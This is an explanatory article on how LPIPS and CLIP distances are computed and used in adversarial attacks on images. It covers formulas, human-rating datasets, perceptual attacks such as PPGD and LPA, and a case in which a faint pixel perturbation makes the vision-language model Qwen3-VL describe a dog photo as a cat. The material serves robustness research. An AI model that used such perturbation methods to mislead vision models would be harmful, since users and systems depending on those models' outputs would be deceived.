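# LPIPS and CLIP distances in adversarial attacks on images: when looking alike and meaning the same come apart

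## What is being claimed when an altered image "looks the same but means something else"

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misjudge it. When the input is an image, the change is often so faint that a person would hardly notice it, and people often describe the altered image as one that "looks the same but means something else". Research on such attacks often uses LPIPS and CLIP to measure similarity. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a distance between two images, computed from the internal activations of a neural network; a lower value means that the images are more alike. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained to place matching pictures and captions close together. Attackers use LPIPS mainly to limit how much an image visibly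 changes. They use CLIP to steer an image towards other content, or to check afterwards how much its content has changed.

Researchers differ on how much the term "adversarial example" covers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) apply it to any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including one built from scratch. They point out that much of the literature reserves it for small changes to a picture the model had handled correctly. LPIPS and CLIP matter most in this narrower case, where there is an original to compare with. An attack is targeted if it must cause one particular mistake, such as labeling a cat as a dog, and untargeted if any mistake counts.

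### A dog on stone steps

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, slightly changed the pixel values of a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps. They then asked Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (VLM) that takes an image and text as input and answers in text, about the altered picture. Qwen3-VL named a cat as the main object. In separate conversations it answered yes to whether the picture contained a cat and no to whether it contained a dog, and its longer description had a tabby cat lying on the stone steps. The cat came from a second photograph, which the researchers had chosen as their target, and the steps came from the original. We call the dog the source content and the cat the target content.

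A digital photograph stores three numbers for every pixel, for red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change that the attacker may make to any of them. For the dog picture it was 4/255, or 1.6% of the scale, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 116 to 124. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change δ to the source image x that solves

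$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\ t)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_{\infty}\le \epsilon$$

where t is the target and the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value. The part after "subject to" is the constraint, which the attack must keep within a limit. The function in front is the objective, the quantity that the attack tries to lower (or, in other attacks, to raise). Either LPIPS or CLIP could stand in either place, and a reader of a paper should find out which stands where. A limit on LPIPS in the constraint restricts the attacker. A high CLIP similarity in the objective is something that the attacker worked to produce, and it counts for less as evidence.

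An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents an image or a text. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Qwen3-VL turns each region of a picture into a separate embedding and passes these to its language model, which never receives the pixels. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the dog picture so that each region's embedding moved towards that of the same region in the cat photograph.

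They computed the change on Qwen3-VL, the same model whose output they wanted to change, which requires full access to the model's internals. Attackers without that access compute the change on a surrogate, an accessible model that is often a CLIP image encoder, and rely on it also working on the attacked model. Most of these surrogate-based attacks use budgets between 8/255 and 16/255. The researchers did not test whether the altered dog picture would mislead any model other than Qwen3-VL.

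The dog picture is also one of the successes. At this budget, 38.2% of 469 source-target image pairs passed all three tests. In another 42.4%, the model confirmed that the target was present but did not name it as the main object, still confirmed that the source was present, or both.

### Three questions in one phrase

"Looks the same but means something else" runs together three questions that need different judges.

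This claim involves three separate questions. The first is whether the image looks changed, which a person judges by comparing it with the original. The second is whether people still see the same content, which a person judges by naming what the altered image shows, without needing the original. The third is whether a model's output indicates the same content, and the answer applies only to that model.

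People readily confuse how an image looks with what it shows. In a pilot study for *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) asked participants whether two images looked the same, and many could not tell whether the question was about the objects in the images or about flaws in one of them. If 90% of viewers in a survey say that two images are the same, they may therefore be judging either the objects or the flaws, depending on how the question was worded.

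How well a model's output supports a claimed change of meaning depends on which model produced it. An independent judge is a model or person that played no part in computing the attack. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, arrange the possible evidence in five levels, from lowest to highest: the attacker's choice of target, the attacked model's own similarity score, recognition of the target by an independent model, effects on tasks such as captioning, and a study of human viewers. Success at one level does not imply success at another. The attacked model's own score is especially weak evidence because the attacker optimises it directly, so it rises whether or not any other model can recognise the target.

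Papers also differ in what they accept as a report. In *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), the VLM writes one short sentence about the altered image and another about the target image. A language model, instructed to ignore fine detail, then rates the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues observe that an answer mentioning both the dog and the cat can still score high on similarity to the target, so they asked about the dog separately.

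The study gives direct evidence of what the model reports for the dog picture, although a single language model scored all the answers and nobody compared its scores with human ones. The only evidence about visible change is the size of the budget. There is no evidence about what people take the altered picture to show, because the study had no human subjects and the printed figure leaves out the altered image. It is a sensible guess that most viewers would still see a dog after a change of four steps in 255.

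### Alike or not, same content or not

If people judge both the look and the content of two images, there are four possible combinations.

| | People see the same content | People see different content |
|---|---|---|
| The images look alike | The dog photograph, and a copy of it moved one pixel to the side | A handwritten "3", and the "5" that results from changing 20 of its pixels |
| The images look different | A televised boxing match, and a pirate's cropped copy of it | The dog photograph, and the cat photograph that served as the target |

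Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The audience will tolerate cropping or a camera pointed at a television as long as it can follow the fight. This kind of attack produces an unrestricted adversarial example. People can easily see the change, but the example is valid as long as they still give the image its original label.

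A viewer who cannot tell two images apart has no basis in the images for reading them differently. So when two images look alike but differ in content, "alike" must mean alike on the whole, with a difference in some detail that the viewer can see and that matters. The "3" and the "5" are one example. Photographs of objects and their look-alikes, such as a dog and a lifelike toy dog on the same steps, are another. CLIP is unreliable on such pairs, according to *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025).

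Read strictly, "looks the same but means something else" describes no image if one person judges both the look and the meaning. The phrase makes sense only when the two judgments come from different sources, usually a person for the look and a model for the meaning. If people see what Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar expect them to see, the altered dog picture still looks like the original and shows a dog, so it belongs in the same cell as the copy moved by one pixel, and only one model's output has changed.

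### Two opposite errors

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways a model can depart from human judgement. Let f(x) be the label the model gives an image x, O(x) the label people give it, and x* an altered version of x within the budget.

In a sensitivity error, the model's label changes, so that f(x*) ≠ f(x), but the label people would give does not. The dog picture is presumably an example. In an invariance error, the model's label stays the same, f(x*) = f(x), although people now see something else, O(x*) ≠ O(x), and can still identify it. The model that still outputs "3" after 20 changed pixels have turned the image into a "5" makes this error. In experiments on handwritten digits, the models that had been made most robust to small changes were the most prone to invariance errors.

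The usual formal definition of a sensitivity error requires that a small alteration to the image change the model's label. It assumes that such a small alteration doesn't change the label people would give. Where that assumption fails, the model may not have made an error. If the altered picture had really come to look like a cat, "cat" would have been the correct label.

Distances can fail in the same two ways. A distance is too sensitive if it increases sharply when viewers notice no change, and too invariant if it barely changes when viewers see a different object.

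### Why attackers moved from pixel norms to learned distances

For years attackers limited visible change with pixel norms, which are computed directly from the differences between pixel values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists the three in common use. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest single change. The 4/255 budget limits L∞. The paper also notes that no distance matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

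A one-pixel shift can produce a large L∞ distance between two photographs that look alike. Suppose a photograph shows a black dog against a white wall. Moving the whole image one pixel to the side changes some values along the dog's outline from 0 to 255. The L∞ distance is now 255/255, almost 64 times the budget for the dog picture, but the photograph looks as it did before. Ghildyal and Liu showed 30 participants pairs of images side by side to test how well people notice such shifts. Participants answered "same" in 80.7% of responses to pairs with a one-pixel shift, against 93.3% for identical pairs. A few viewers do seem to notice the shift, at least when they know there may be one.

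Pixel norms also fail in the other direction. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise to another copy so that it had the same L2 distance from the original. The noise is invisible, but the pineapple changes what the image shows. Any L2 budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. A different norm does not seem to help either, since a behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found none that fits human perception.

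Ideally, attackers would limit the true perceptual distance between two images, meaning how different they appear to people. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, posit this distance and a threshold below which people cannot tell the images apart. Because nobody can compute the distance, they use LPIPS instead and require its value between the original and altered images to stay under a limit. LPIPS improves on L2, but small shifts can still change which image is rated as closer to a reference. Ghildyal and Liu used each measure to rank two distorted images by their closeness to a reference, then shifted the distorted images by one pixel. On images 64 pixels wide, the ranking reversed in 12.3% of cases with L2 and 6.8% with LPIPS; on images 256 pixels wide, the figures were 3.6% and 2.8%.

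LPIPS and CLIP distances are learned from different kinds of data. Zhang, Isola and colleagues built LPIPS from people's comparisons of image patches (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, 2018). LPIPS is meant to measure visible change, and they kept the patches to 64 by 64 pixels partly so that high-level content would not influence the answers. CLIP is trained on images and captions to raise the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lower it for mismatched ones (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). No one compares an original image with an altered copy during this training.

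Two images can have a high CLIP similarity without showing the same content. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes sparse images with no recognisable content whose embeddings, in an open version of CLIP, are close enough to a chosen target that a search for the target returns them. Yet some evaluations more or less treat LPIPS as a measure of looks and CLIP as a measure of meaning. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026), which studies attacks that make a vision-language model produce needlessly long answers, offers the high CLIP similarity between original and altered images as a sign that their representation has hardly drifted.

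LPIPS or CLIP distances might be used to judge whether an image looks changed, whether people still see the same content, or whether a model still identifies the same content. For the second question, Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always gives the right answer is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Such a distance would always put images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels. Anyone who had it could keep one labelled image of each class, give every new image the label of the nearest one, and never make a mistake.

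## Computing the two distances, and what human ratings they were built to match

LPIPS compares two images location by location, using activations from several layers of a neural network. CLIP's image encoder produces a single embedding for the whole image.

### LPIPS step by step

Each layer of an image network covers the picture with a grid. At every position of the grid it computes a list of numbers, the activations, with one number per channel. A channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as a vertical edge in an early layer or a furry texture in a later one. Computing LPIPS between an original x and an altered image x′ takes six steps:

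1. Pass both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position, divide the list of activations by its length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Subtract the altered image's list from the original's.
4. Multiply each channel's difference by a fixed weight for that channel.
5. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
6. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

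As a formula, the 2018 version by Zhang, Isola and colleagues is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|\,\omega_l\odot\left(\hat g^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat g^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\right)\right\|_2^2$$

where ĝ is the normalised list at row h and column w of layer l, H and W are the height and width of that layer's grid, ω holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

Suppose a network has a single layer with two positions and two channels, and the channel weights are 0.5 and 1.

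| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, activations | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Altered, activations | (4, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Original, normalised | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Altered, normalised | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Difference | (−0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Difference after weighting | (−0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0) |
| Squared and added | 0.05 | 0 |

The LPIPS distance is the average over the two positions, 0.025. Position 2 adds nothing to it, although its first activation fell from 5 to 2, because normalising keeps the proportions between channels and discards their overall strength. Weakening a pattern therefore adds less to the distance than replacing it with another.

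Zhang, Isola and colleagues fitted the channel weights in LPIPS to people's judgments about image patches. The rest of the network is usually trained to label photographs, so human ratings affect only a small part of the calculation.

### One name, several scales

Laidlaw and colleagues compute LPIPS differently. They leave out the channel weights and take the square root of the total:

$$d_{\text{root}}(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|\hat g^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat g^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\right\|_2^2}$$

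They drop the weights because LPIPS tracks human vision well without them, and nobody then has to collect human judgements to fit them. Without the weights, position 1 in the toy example contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, the average over both positions is 0.04, and its square root is 0.2. The same two images are 0.025 apart in the weighted squared form, 0.04 in the unweighted squared form and 0.2 in the root form, and a paper may call any of these numbers "LPIPS".

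Whether the distance is squared matters most when setting a limit on it. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, Laidlaw and colleagues allowed the altered image to be at a distance of up to 0.5 from the original, which is 0.25 in the unweighted squared form. Anyone who copied the 0.5 into code that computes the squared form would allow unsquared distances of up to 0.71, 41% more than the original limit.

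No rule converts either figure into the weighted form, because the weighted form depends on which channels changed, and a single LPIPS number doesn't contain that information. Suppose position 1 had instead changed from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.28) after normalising. The root distance would still be 0.2, but the weighted squared distance would be 0.039 instead of 0.025, because nearly all of the change would fall on the channel with the larger weight.

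If no activation is negative, which is usual for these networks, the squared differences between two normalised lists of activations add up to at most 2. With five compared layers, as in the LPIPS version of AlexNet, the maximum distance is therefore 10 in the unweighted squared form and about 3.2 in the root form.

LPIPS distances also depend on the choice of network, or backbone. Laidlaw and colleagues computed LPIPS with several networks and compared each version with how often viewers noticed various attacks. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gave the best match, with a correlation of 0.94, and the newer ResNet-50 came close. Each data point in that correlation is an average over many images, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well LPIPS works on any single image. Even an untrained network did better than the L2 pixel distance, so part of LPIPS's advantage over pixel norms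 must come from how it compares images, not from training.

Image size affects the distance because step 6 averages over grid positions. If the same small altered region appears in a picture twice as wide and twice as high, the grid has four times as many positions. The alteration then adds only a quarter as much to the squared form and half as much to the root form, even though viewers may find it just as obvious.

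A channel in a given layer covers a fixed number of pixels, so if the dog photograph is enlarged, those pixels might show a few hairs where they used to show an ear. The weights were fitted to human judgments of patches of 64 by 64 pixels, so applying LPIPS to a large photograph assumes that the weights still hold at that scale.

### How CLIP learns its embeddings

In one step of CLIP's training, the two encoders process a batch of N images and their N captions. This gives N² cosine similarities, of which N belong to true pairs. For image i, with caption i as the right one, the training lowers the quantity

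$$-\log\frac{e^{\,s\cos(\phi(x_i),\,\psi(t_i))}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\cos(\phi(x_i),\,\psi(t_j))}}$$

where φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder and s is a scaling factor that CLIP also learns. The fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption out of the N in the batch. A matching term does the same for each caption against all the images.

After training, we can compare any two embeddings by their cosine. The image-to-image cosine compares φ(x) with φ(x′), and the image-to-text cosine compares φ(x) with ψ(t). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. The dog photograph has the embedding (2, 1, 2), the cat photograph (1, 2, 2), the caption "a dog" (2, 1, −2) and the caption "a cat" (1, 2, −2). Each embedding has length 3, so to find the cosine of any two, we multiply their matching numbers, add the products and divide by 9. For the two photographs,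 the cosine is (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2)/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

| | Dog photograph | Cat photograph | "a dog" | "a cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Cat photograph | 0.89 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |

Both photographs score highest with the right caption, so this toy CLIP labels them correctly. But the dog photograph is far closer to the cat photograph than to its own caption, because the third number is positive for every image and negative for every text, regardless of the animal.

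### The gap between images and texts

In real CLIP models, image embeddings and text embeddings also lie in separate regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. A good caption often has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its picture, and two photographs of unrelated things can easily score higher than that.

The training formula suggests why the gap persists. Lowering every image-to-text cosine by the same amount would shrink the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so only the right caption's lead over the wrong ones matters. The scaling factor also makes a small lead enough. At s = 100, the largest value CLIP's developers allowed, the lead of 0.11 in the table makes the right caption about 60,000 times as probable as the wrong one. Training then gains almost nothing by moving images and texts closer together. Image-to-image cosines do not appear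 in the formula.

So an evaluator cannot directly compare a cosine between two images with a cosine between an image and a text. If an altered dog picture has a cosine of 0.85 with the original photograph and 0.30 with the text "a cat", these figures do not show that the picture is still much more dog than cat. A fair comparison uses the same kind of cosine on both sides, such as the altered picture's cosines with "a dog" and with "a cat", and gives the same two figures for the unaltered picture.

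CLIPScore is the best-known measure based on the image-to-text cosine. It rates a caption against the picture, without a human-written caption for comparison. The original formula multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero, but some software multiplies by 100 instead, so a cosine of 0.3 can appear as 0.75 or 30.

### From a cosine to a distance

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, turn the image-to-image cosine into a distance with

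$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))}$$

For the dog and cat photographs in the example, this is the root of 1/9, or 0.33. Many papers leave out the root and use one minus the cosine. Croce and colleagues note that this version breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B.

Suppose one minus the cosine is 0.04 between an original and a cropped copy, and again 0.04 between the cropped copy and an altered version of it. It can then be as high as 0.157 between the original and the altered version, which is more than the sum of 0.08. If we take the square root, each step is 0.2 and the direct distance is at most 0.396, which is below the sum of 0.4. Adding the square roots for several small changes gives a reliable upper limit on the total.

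The root form equals the straight-line distance between the two embeddings, each scaled to length 1, divided by √2. Croce and colleagues call it a pseudometric because two different images can be at distance zero, which happens whenever the encoder gives them embeddings that point in the same direction. A CLIP distance of zero therefore doesn't prove that two images look alike.

This formula is closely related to LPIPS. At each position, the squared difference between two normalised lists of activations equals 2(1 − their cosine similarity). Unweighted LPIPS therefore combines many cosine comparisons, one for every position in every layer, while CLIP makes a single comparison at the end. If a dog moves from the left of a picture to the right, LPIPS measures a change in both places, but CLIP's embedding may hardly change, since the same caption would fit both pictures.

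As with LPIPS, a report of a CLIP distance should name the network used, because CLIP models differ in size, design and training data. Each model also takes images of a fixed size, such as 336 by 336 pixels for one of OpenAI's larger versions, so software usually shrinks a large photograph before CLIP processes it.

### Two collections of human ratings

Researchers check distances like these against human judgment with a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test. A viewer sees a reference image and two candidates and picks the candidate closer to the reference. The distance's score is the share of cases in which the viewer's pick also has the smaller distance to the reference, and random guessing would score 50%.

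Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected the ratings for LPIPS in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). Each triplet in it has a reference, which is a 64-pixel patch cut from a real photograph, and two candidates, which are damaged copies of that patch. Some of the damage is traditional, such as blur and noise, and some comes from neural networks that process images. BAPPS has about 188,000 triplets, with an average of 2.6 ratings each.

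*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity), which uses whole images rather than patches. It was designed to cover differences that fall between pixel damage and a change of category, so its images vary in pose, perspective, colour, the number of items and the shape of objects. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced all of them, making each reference and its two candidates from the same prompt, "An image of a" followed by a category.

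The researchers began with 100,000 triplets and showed them to paid online participants in ten rounds. They dropped a triplet as soon as participants chose different candidates, and kept only those with at least six votes at the end. Participants also saw trick questions, in which one candidate was the reference itself and the other came from an unrelated prompt. The researchers discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who got at least one of these wrong. The final dataset has 20,019 triplets, with an average of seven votes each.

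This selection makes NIGHTS a clean test but also an easier one, because it removed roughly four out of five triplets, many because viewers disagreed. BAPPS kept the triplets on which viewers disagreed. If two out of three viewers choose one candidate, even a perfect distance can agree with only two of them. A score of 73% on BAPPS may therefore be closer to the best possible result than 85% on NIGHTS.

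Fu and colleagues used most of NIGHTS to train a new distance, also called DreamSim. It joins the embeddings of three image encoders: OpenAI's CLIP, an open-source CLIP, and DINO, which learned from images alone, without captions or labels. For each triplet, the training lowers

$$\max\left(0,\ 0.05-(d_{\text{far}}-d_{\text{near}})\right)$$

where "near" is the candidate that people chose. Once the other candidate is at least 0.05 further away, the triplet has no more influence. The researchers adjusted less than 1% of the encoders' parameters in this way. Agreement with people on the part of NIGHTS they had held back rose from 90.8% to 96.2%.

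### How often the distances agree with people

Croce and colleagues give scores for several distances on both datasets. All of these are for unattacked images.

| Distance | NIGHTS | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|
| R-LPIPS (LPIPS trained to resist attacks) | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 65.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 71.5% |
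| DreamSim | 96.2% | 73.1% |

The labels after "CLIP" and "DINO" name the image encoder's design. ViT-L/14 is the largest encoder in the table but has the lowest score of the CLIP models on both datasets, so a larger model does not necessarily approximate a human viewer better.

R-LPIPS was trained on BAPPS and does well there, but it does worse than every CLIP model on NIGHTS. Fu and colleagues found that the original LPIPS also matched human judgments on NIGHTS less often than either DINO or the open-source CLIP. When they used each distance to search a large collection for similar pictures, LPIPS tended to return pictures with a similar background colour, while the open-source CLIP tended to return pictures of the same kind of object. LPIPS is usually used to compare looks and CLIP to compare content, but this difference is only a tendency, since CLIP still matches human judgments about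 two times in three on damaged patches, where only the look changes.

DreamSim leads on NIGHTS partly because it was trained on the same kind of triplets. On BAPPS, which it was not trained on, it leads DINO by only 1.6 percentage points. Croce and colleagues report that encoders further trained on adversarial examples reach up to 92.3% on NIGHTS without learning from any human ratings.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics*, tested similar models on a wider range of tasks using UniSim-Bench, their benchmark of 25 datasets. Their CLIP scores on NIGHTS and BAPPS are within about 1.5 points of those in the table. They also asked LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model, the question in words, and its answers matched human judgments on 91.3% of NIGHTS triplets and 67.0% of BAPPS triplets.

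UniSim-Bench also covers the image-to-text cosine. On five datasets in which people judged which of two images better fits a text, CLIP ViT-B/32 agreed with them 70.6% of the time on average. On three datasets that ask which of two captions better fits an image, the average was 75.0%. The task gets much harder with more options. When Ghazanfari and colleagues offered eight images for each text, their CLIP-based metric picked the right one almost half the time, and the ordinary CLIP model they started from did so about a third as often, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. So a small difference in CLIPScore between two images is weak evidence that people would prefer the higher-scoring one.

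Researchers have since trained other models on NIGHTS, which makes some newer scores harder to interpret. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes a model trained on 1,000 NIGHTS triplets and tested on 135 visual-similarity questions from the BLINK benchmark. Those questions come from the same source as NIGHTS, so the researchers first removed any training triplet with an image nearly identical to one in BLINK. Without such a check, a high score could partly reflect images the model had already seen.

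### Why "which is closer?" is not "is it the same thing?"

A 2AFC score depends only on which of two candidates a metric places closer to the reference. A metric that puts them at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 makes the same choice as one that puts them at 5 and 6, and squaring every distance or taking its root doesn't change the score. DreamSim's 96.2% therefore shows that it ranks candidates much as people do, but it doesn't show the distance at which people start to see a difference or the distance at which they start to see a different object. An attack limit needs such a threshold, which a 2AFC score cannot supply.

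The chosen candidate may also look quite different from the reference. Fu and colleagues tested this by showing people images from NIGHTS for half a second each, with another picture between the reference and its variant. They then asked whether the reference and variant were identical, and participants said yes for only 20.4% of the variants. So the chosen candidate is usually the more similar of two pictures that both visibly differ from the reference.

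In both datasets, the three images in a triplet are meant to show the same thing. In BAPPS, both candidates are damaged copies of the reference patch. In NIGHTS, all three images come from the same prompt, so if the reference is a dog, both candidates are meant to be dogs. A distance could therefore match human judgments on every triplet in both datasets without being tested on a change of subject, such as a dog turning into a cat.

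Some evidence suggests that matching people on these comparisons makes a distance worse at recognising categories. Fu and colleagues found that training on NIGHTS improved agreement with people on BAPPS but reduced it on THINGS, a dataset in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. They suggest that people who judge quickly go by appearance more than by category. Ghazanfari and colleagues ran a similar test in which two images came from one broad class and the third from another, but class labels rather than viewers determined the right answer. CLIP ViT-B/32 found the odd one out in 71.3% of cases, and a DreamSim version with the same encoder design found it in 61.4%; guessing would give 33%. Their own metric, trained on several kinds of human comparison at once, also did worse than the CLIP model it was based on, with its ViT-L/14 version scoring 53.7% against CLIP's 65.8%.

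Suppose the reference is the photograph of the dog on stone steps. One candidate shows a cat on the same steps in the same light, and the other shows the same dog running on a beach. A viewer judging by overall appearance may well choose the cat, in which case a distance would count as correct if it were smaller for the cat picture. If asked which picture shows the same animal, the viewer would choose the dog on the beach.

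## Limiting visible change with LPIPS, and choosing the limit

Researchers can't tell from 2AFC scores where to set a limit on visible change, so they need other evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues built attacks that keep LPIPS below a chosen limit, then asked people how often they noticed the changes.

### The constrained problem

Let x be an image with the correct label y, and let f be a classifier. Laidlaw and colleagues define an altered image x′ as an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ β, where d is the root form of LPIPS and β is the limit, which is separate from the pixel budget ε. A threat model defines what an attacker may do, and they call the set of images that meet these conditions the neural perceptual threat model.

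A classifier gives each label i a score z, and it outputs the label with the highest score. The attack tries to raise the margin, which is the lead of the best wrong label over the right one:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(x')\quad \text{subject to}\quad d(x,x')\le\beta,\qquad \mathcal{L}(x')=\max_{i\neq y}z_i(x')-z_y(x')$$

Suppose the dog photograph scores 9 for "dog", 6 for "cat" and 4 for "fox". The margin is the highest wrong score minus the "dog" score, or 6 − 9 = −3, and the attack succeeds once the margin rises above zero. The attack is untargeted because any wrong label will do. LPIPS appears only in the constraint, so a low LPIPS distance in the results shows that the attack kept to its limit, not that people saw no change.

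### Two ways to search within the limit

Software can easily enforce a pixel budget by cutting each value back to the allowed range separately. This doesn't work for LPIPS, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore developed two methods that solve the problem approximately.

Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) alters the image in small steps. For each step it treats the classifier and the LPIPS network as linear, which is roughly true for very small changes. Let g be the list of rates at which the margin rises with each pixel value, and let J be the table of rates at which each LPIPS activation changes with each pixel value. The best step δ of LPIPS size η solves

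$$\max_{\delta}\ g^{\top}\delta\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|J\delta\|_2\le\eta$$

and the solution is

$$\delta^{*}=\eta\,\frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1}g}{\|J(J^{\top}J)^{-1}g\|_2}$$

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and raising either by one unit raises the margin by 1, so g = (1, 1). The same change moves the LPIPS activations by 2 for the first value and by 0.5 for the second. With η = 0.1, the best step is (0.012, 0.194), which raises the margin by about 0.21. Changing both values equally at the same LPIPS distance would raise it by only 0.10. Nearly all of the change in the best step is to the second value, where LPIPS is less sensitive. If viewers are more sensitive to that value than LPIPS is, they will notice more change than the LPIPS distance would lead us to expect.

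For a real network, J is far too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the step. If a step takes the image past the limit, the method moves it back within the limit before continuing.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(x')-\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ d(x,x')-\beta\right)$$

The penalty is zero up to the limit. Beyond it, the penalty is λ times the excess. If the limit is 0.5 and the image is at 0.6, the penalty is 0.1 with λ = 1, and a gain in the margin of more than 0.1 would outweigh it. With λ = 100, the penalty is 10. Laidlaw and colleagues start with a small λ and multiply it by ten whenever the search ends outside the limit. If the final image is still outside, they pull it back as in PPGD.

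Neither PPGD nor LPA is certain to find the most damaging image within the limit, and the results depend heavily on how the search is done. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of pulling images back within the limit, using the same classifier and the same limit of 0.5. Under PPGD, the classifier was still right on 45.2% of images with the first and 28.7% with the second. Under LPA, it was right on 4.2% and 2.4%. A model that withstands one search up to some LPIPS distance may therefore still fail under a better search at the same distance.

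### Which network measures the distance

An attack is self-bounded if the attacked classifier also computes LPIPS, and externally bounded if a separate network computes it.

A self-bounded attack has to change the classifier's output while leaving many of the activations that lead to that output almost unchanged. An externally bounded attack can use patterns that affect the classifier strongly but the measuring network only weakly, which probably explains much of its greater success. Against one ResNet-50 classifier, self-bounded LPA left 39.6% to 53.8% of images correctly labelled, compared with the 2.4% to 4.2% reported above for LPA bounded by AlexNet distances. The self-bounded limit was 0.25 instead of 0.5, but AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large as ResNet-50 distances, so the two limits are roughly equivalent.

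Self-bounded limits also make models hard to compare, because each model's limit is based on a different measure of change. For this reason, and because AlexNet's distances matched viewers' answers best, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the change with AlexNet in their main evaluations.

### Training classifiers on these attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it learns and teaching it the right label for each altered image. Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) does this with a faster version of LPA. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a PAT classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, using five attacks that were not part of its training. Two limited the size of the pixel changes, measured by the L2 or L∞ norm, and the others bent the image slightly, changed its colours or altered its JPEG encoding. The PAT classifier labelled 32.5% of images correctly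 under every one of the five attacks, compared with 12.3% for a classifier trained on L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on L∞ attacks.

According to the researchers, the advantage arises because equally visible attacks of different kinds have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel distances. A pixel limit wide enough for all of them would therefore be too wide to train with. However, PAT was less accurate than ordinary training on unaltered photographs (72.6% against 89.1%).

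These figures are from 2020 and cover classifiers that choose among 100 labels, so they are weak evidence about the robustness of current vision-language models. Later work has also used adversarial training to improve the distances themselves, as Croce and colleagues did with CLIP encoders.

### How often people notice a change at a given limit

To test how visible their attacks were, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants pairs of images, each made up of a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an altered copy, in random order. Participants saw the first image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the second image for one second. They then said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. Participants also saw some identical pairs and called 4.1% of them "different", which is the false-alarm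 rate.

Perceptibility here is the share of altered pairs that participants called "different". Laidlaw and colleagues measured it for seven attacks, each at three limits.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG encoding | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Bending the image | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Changing colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
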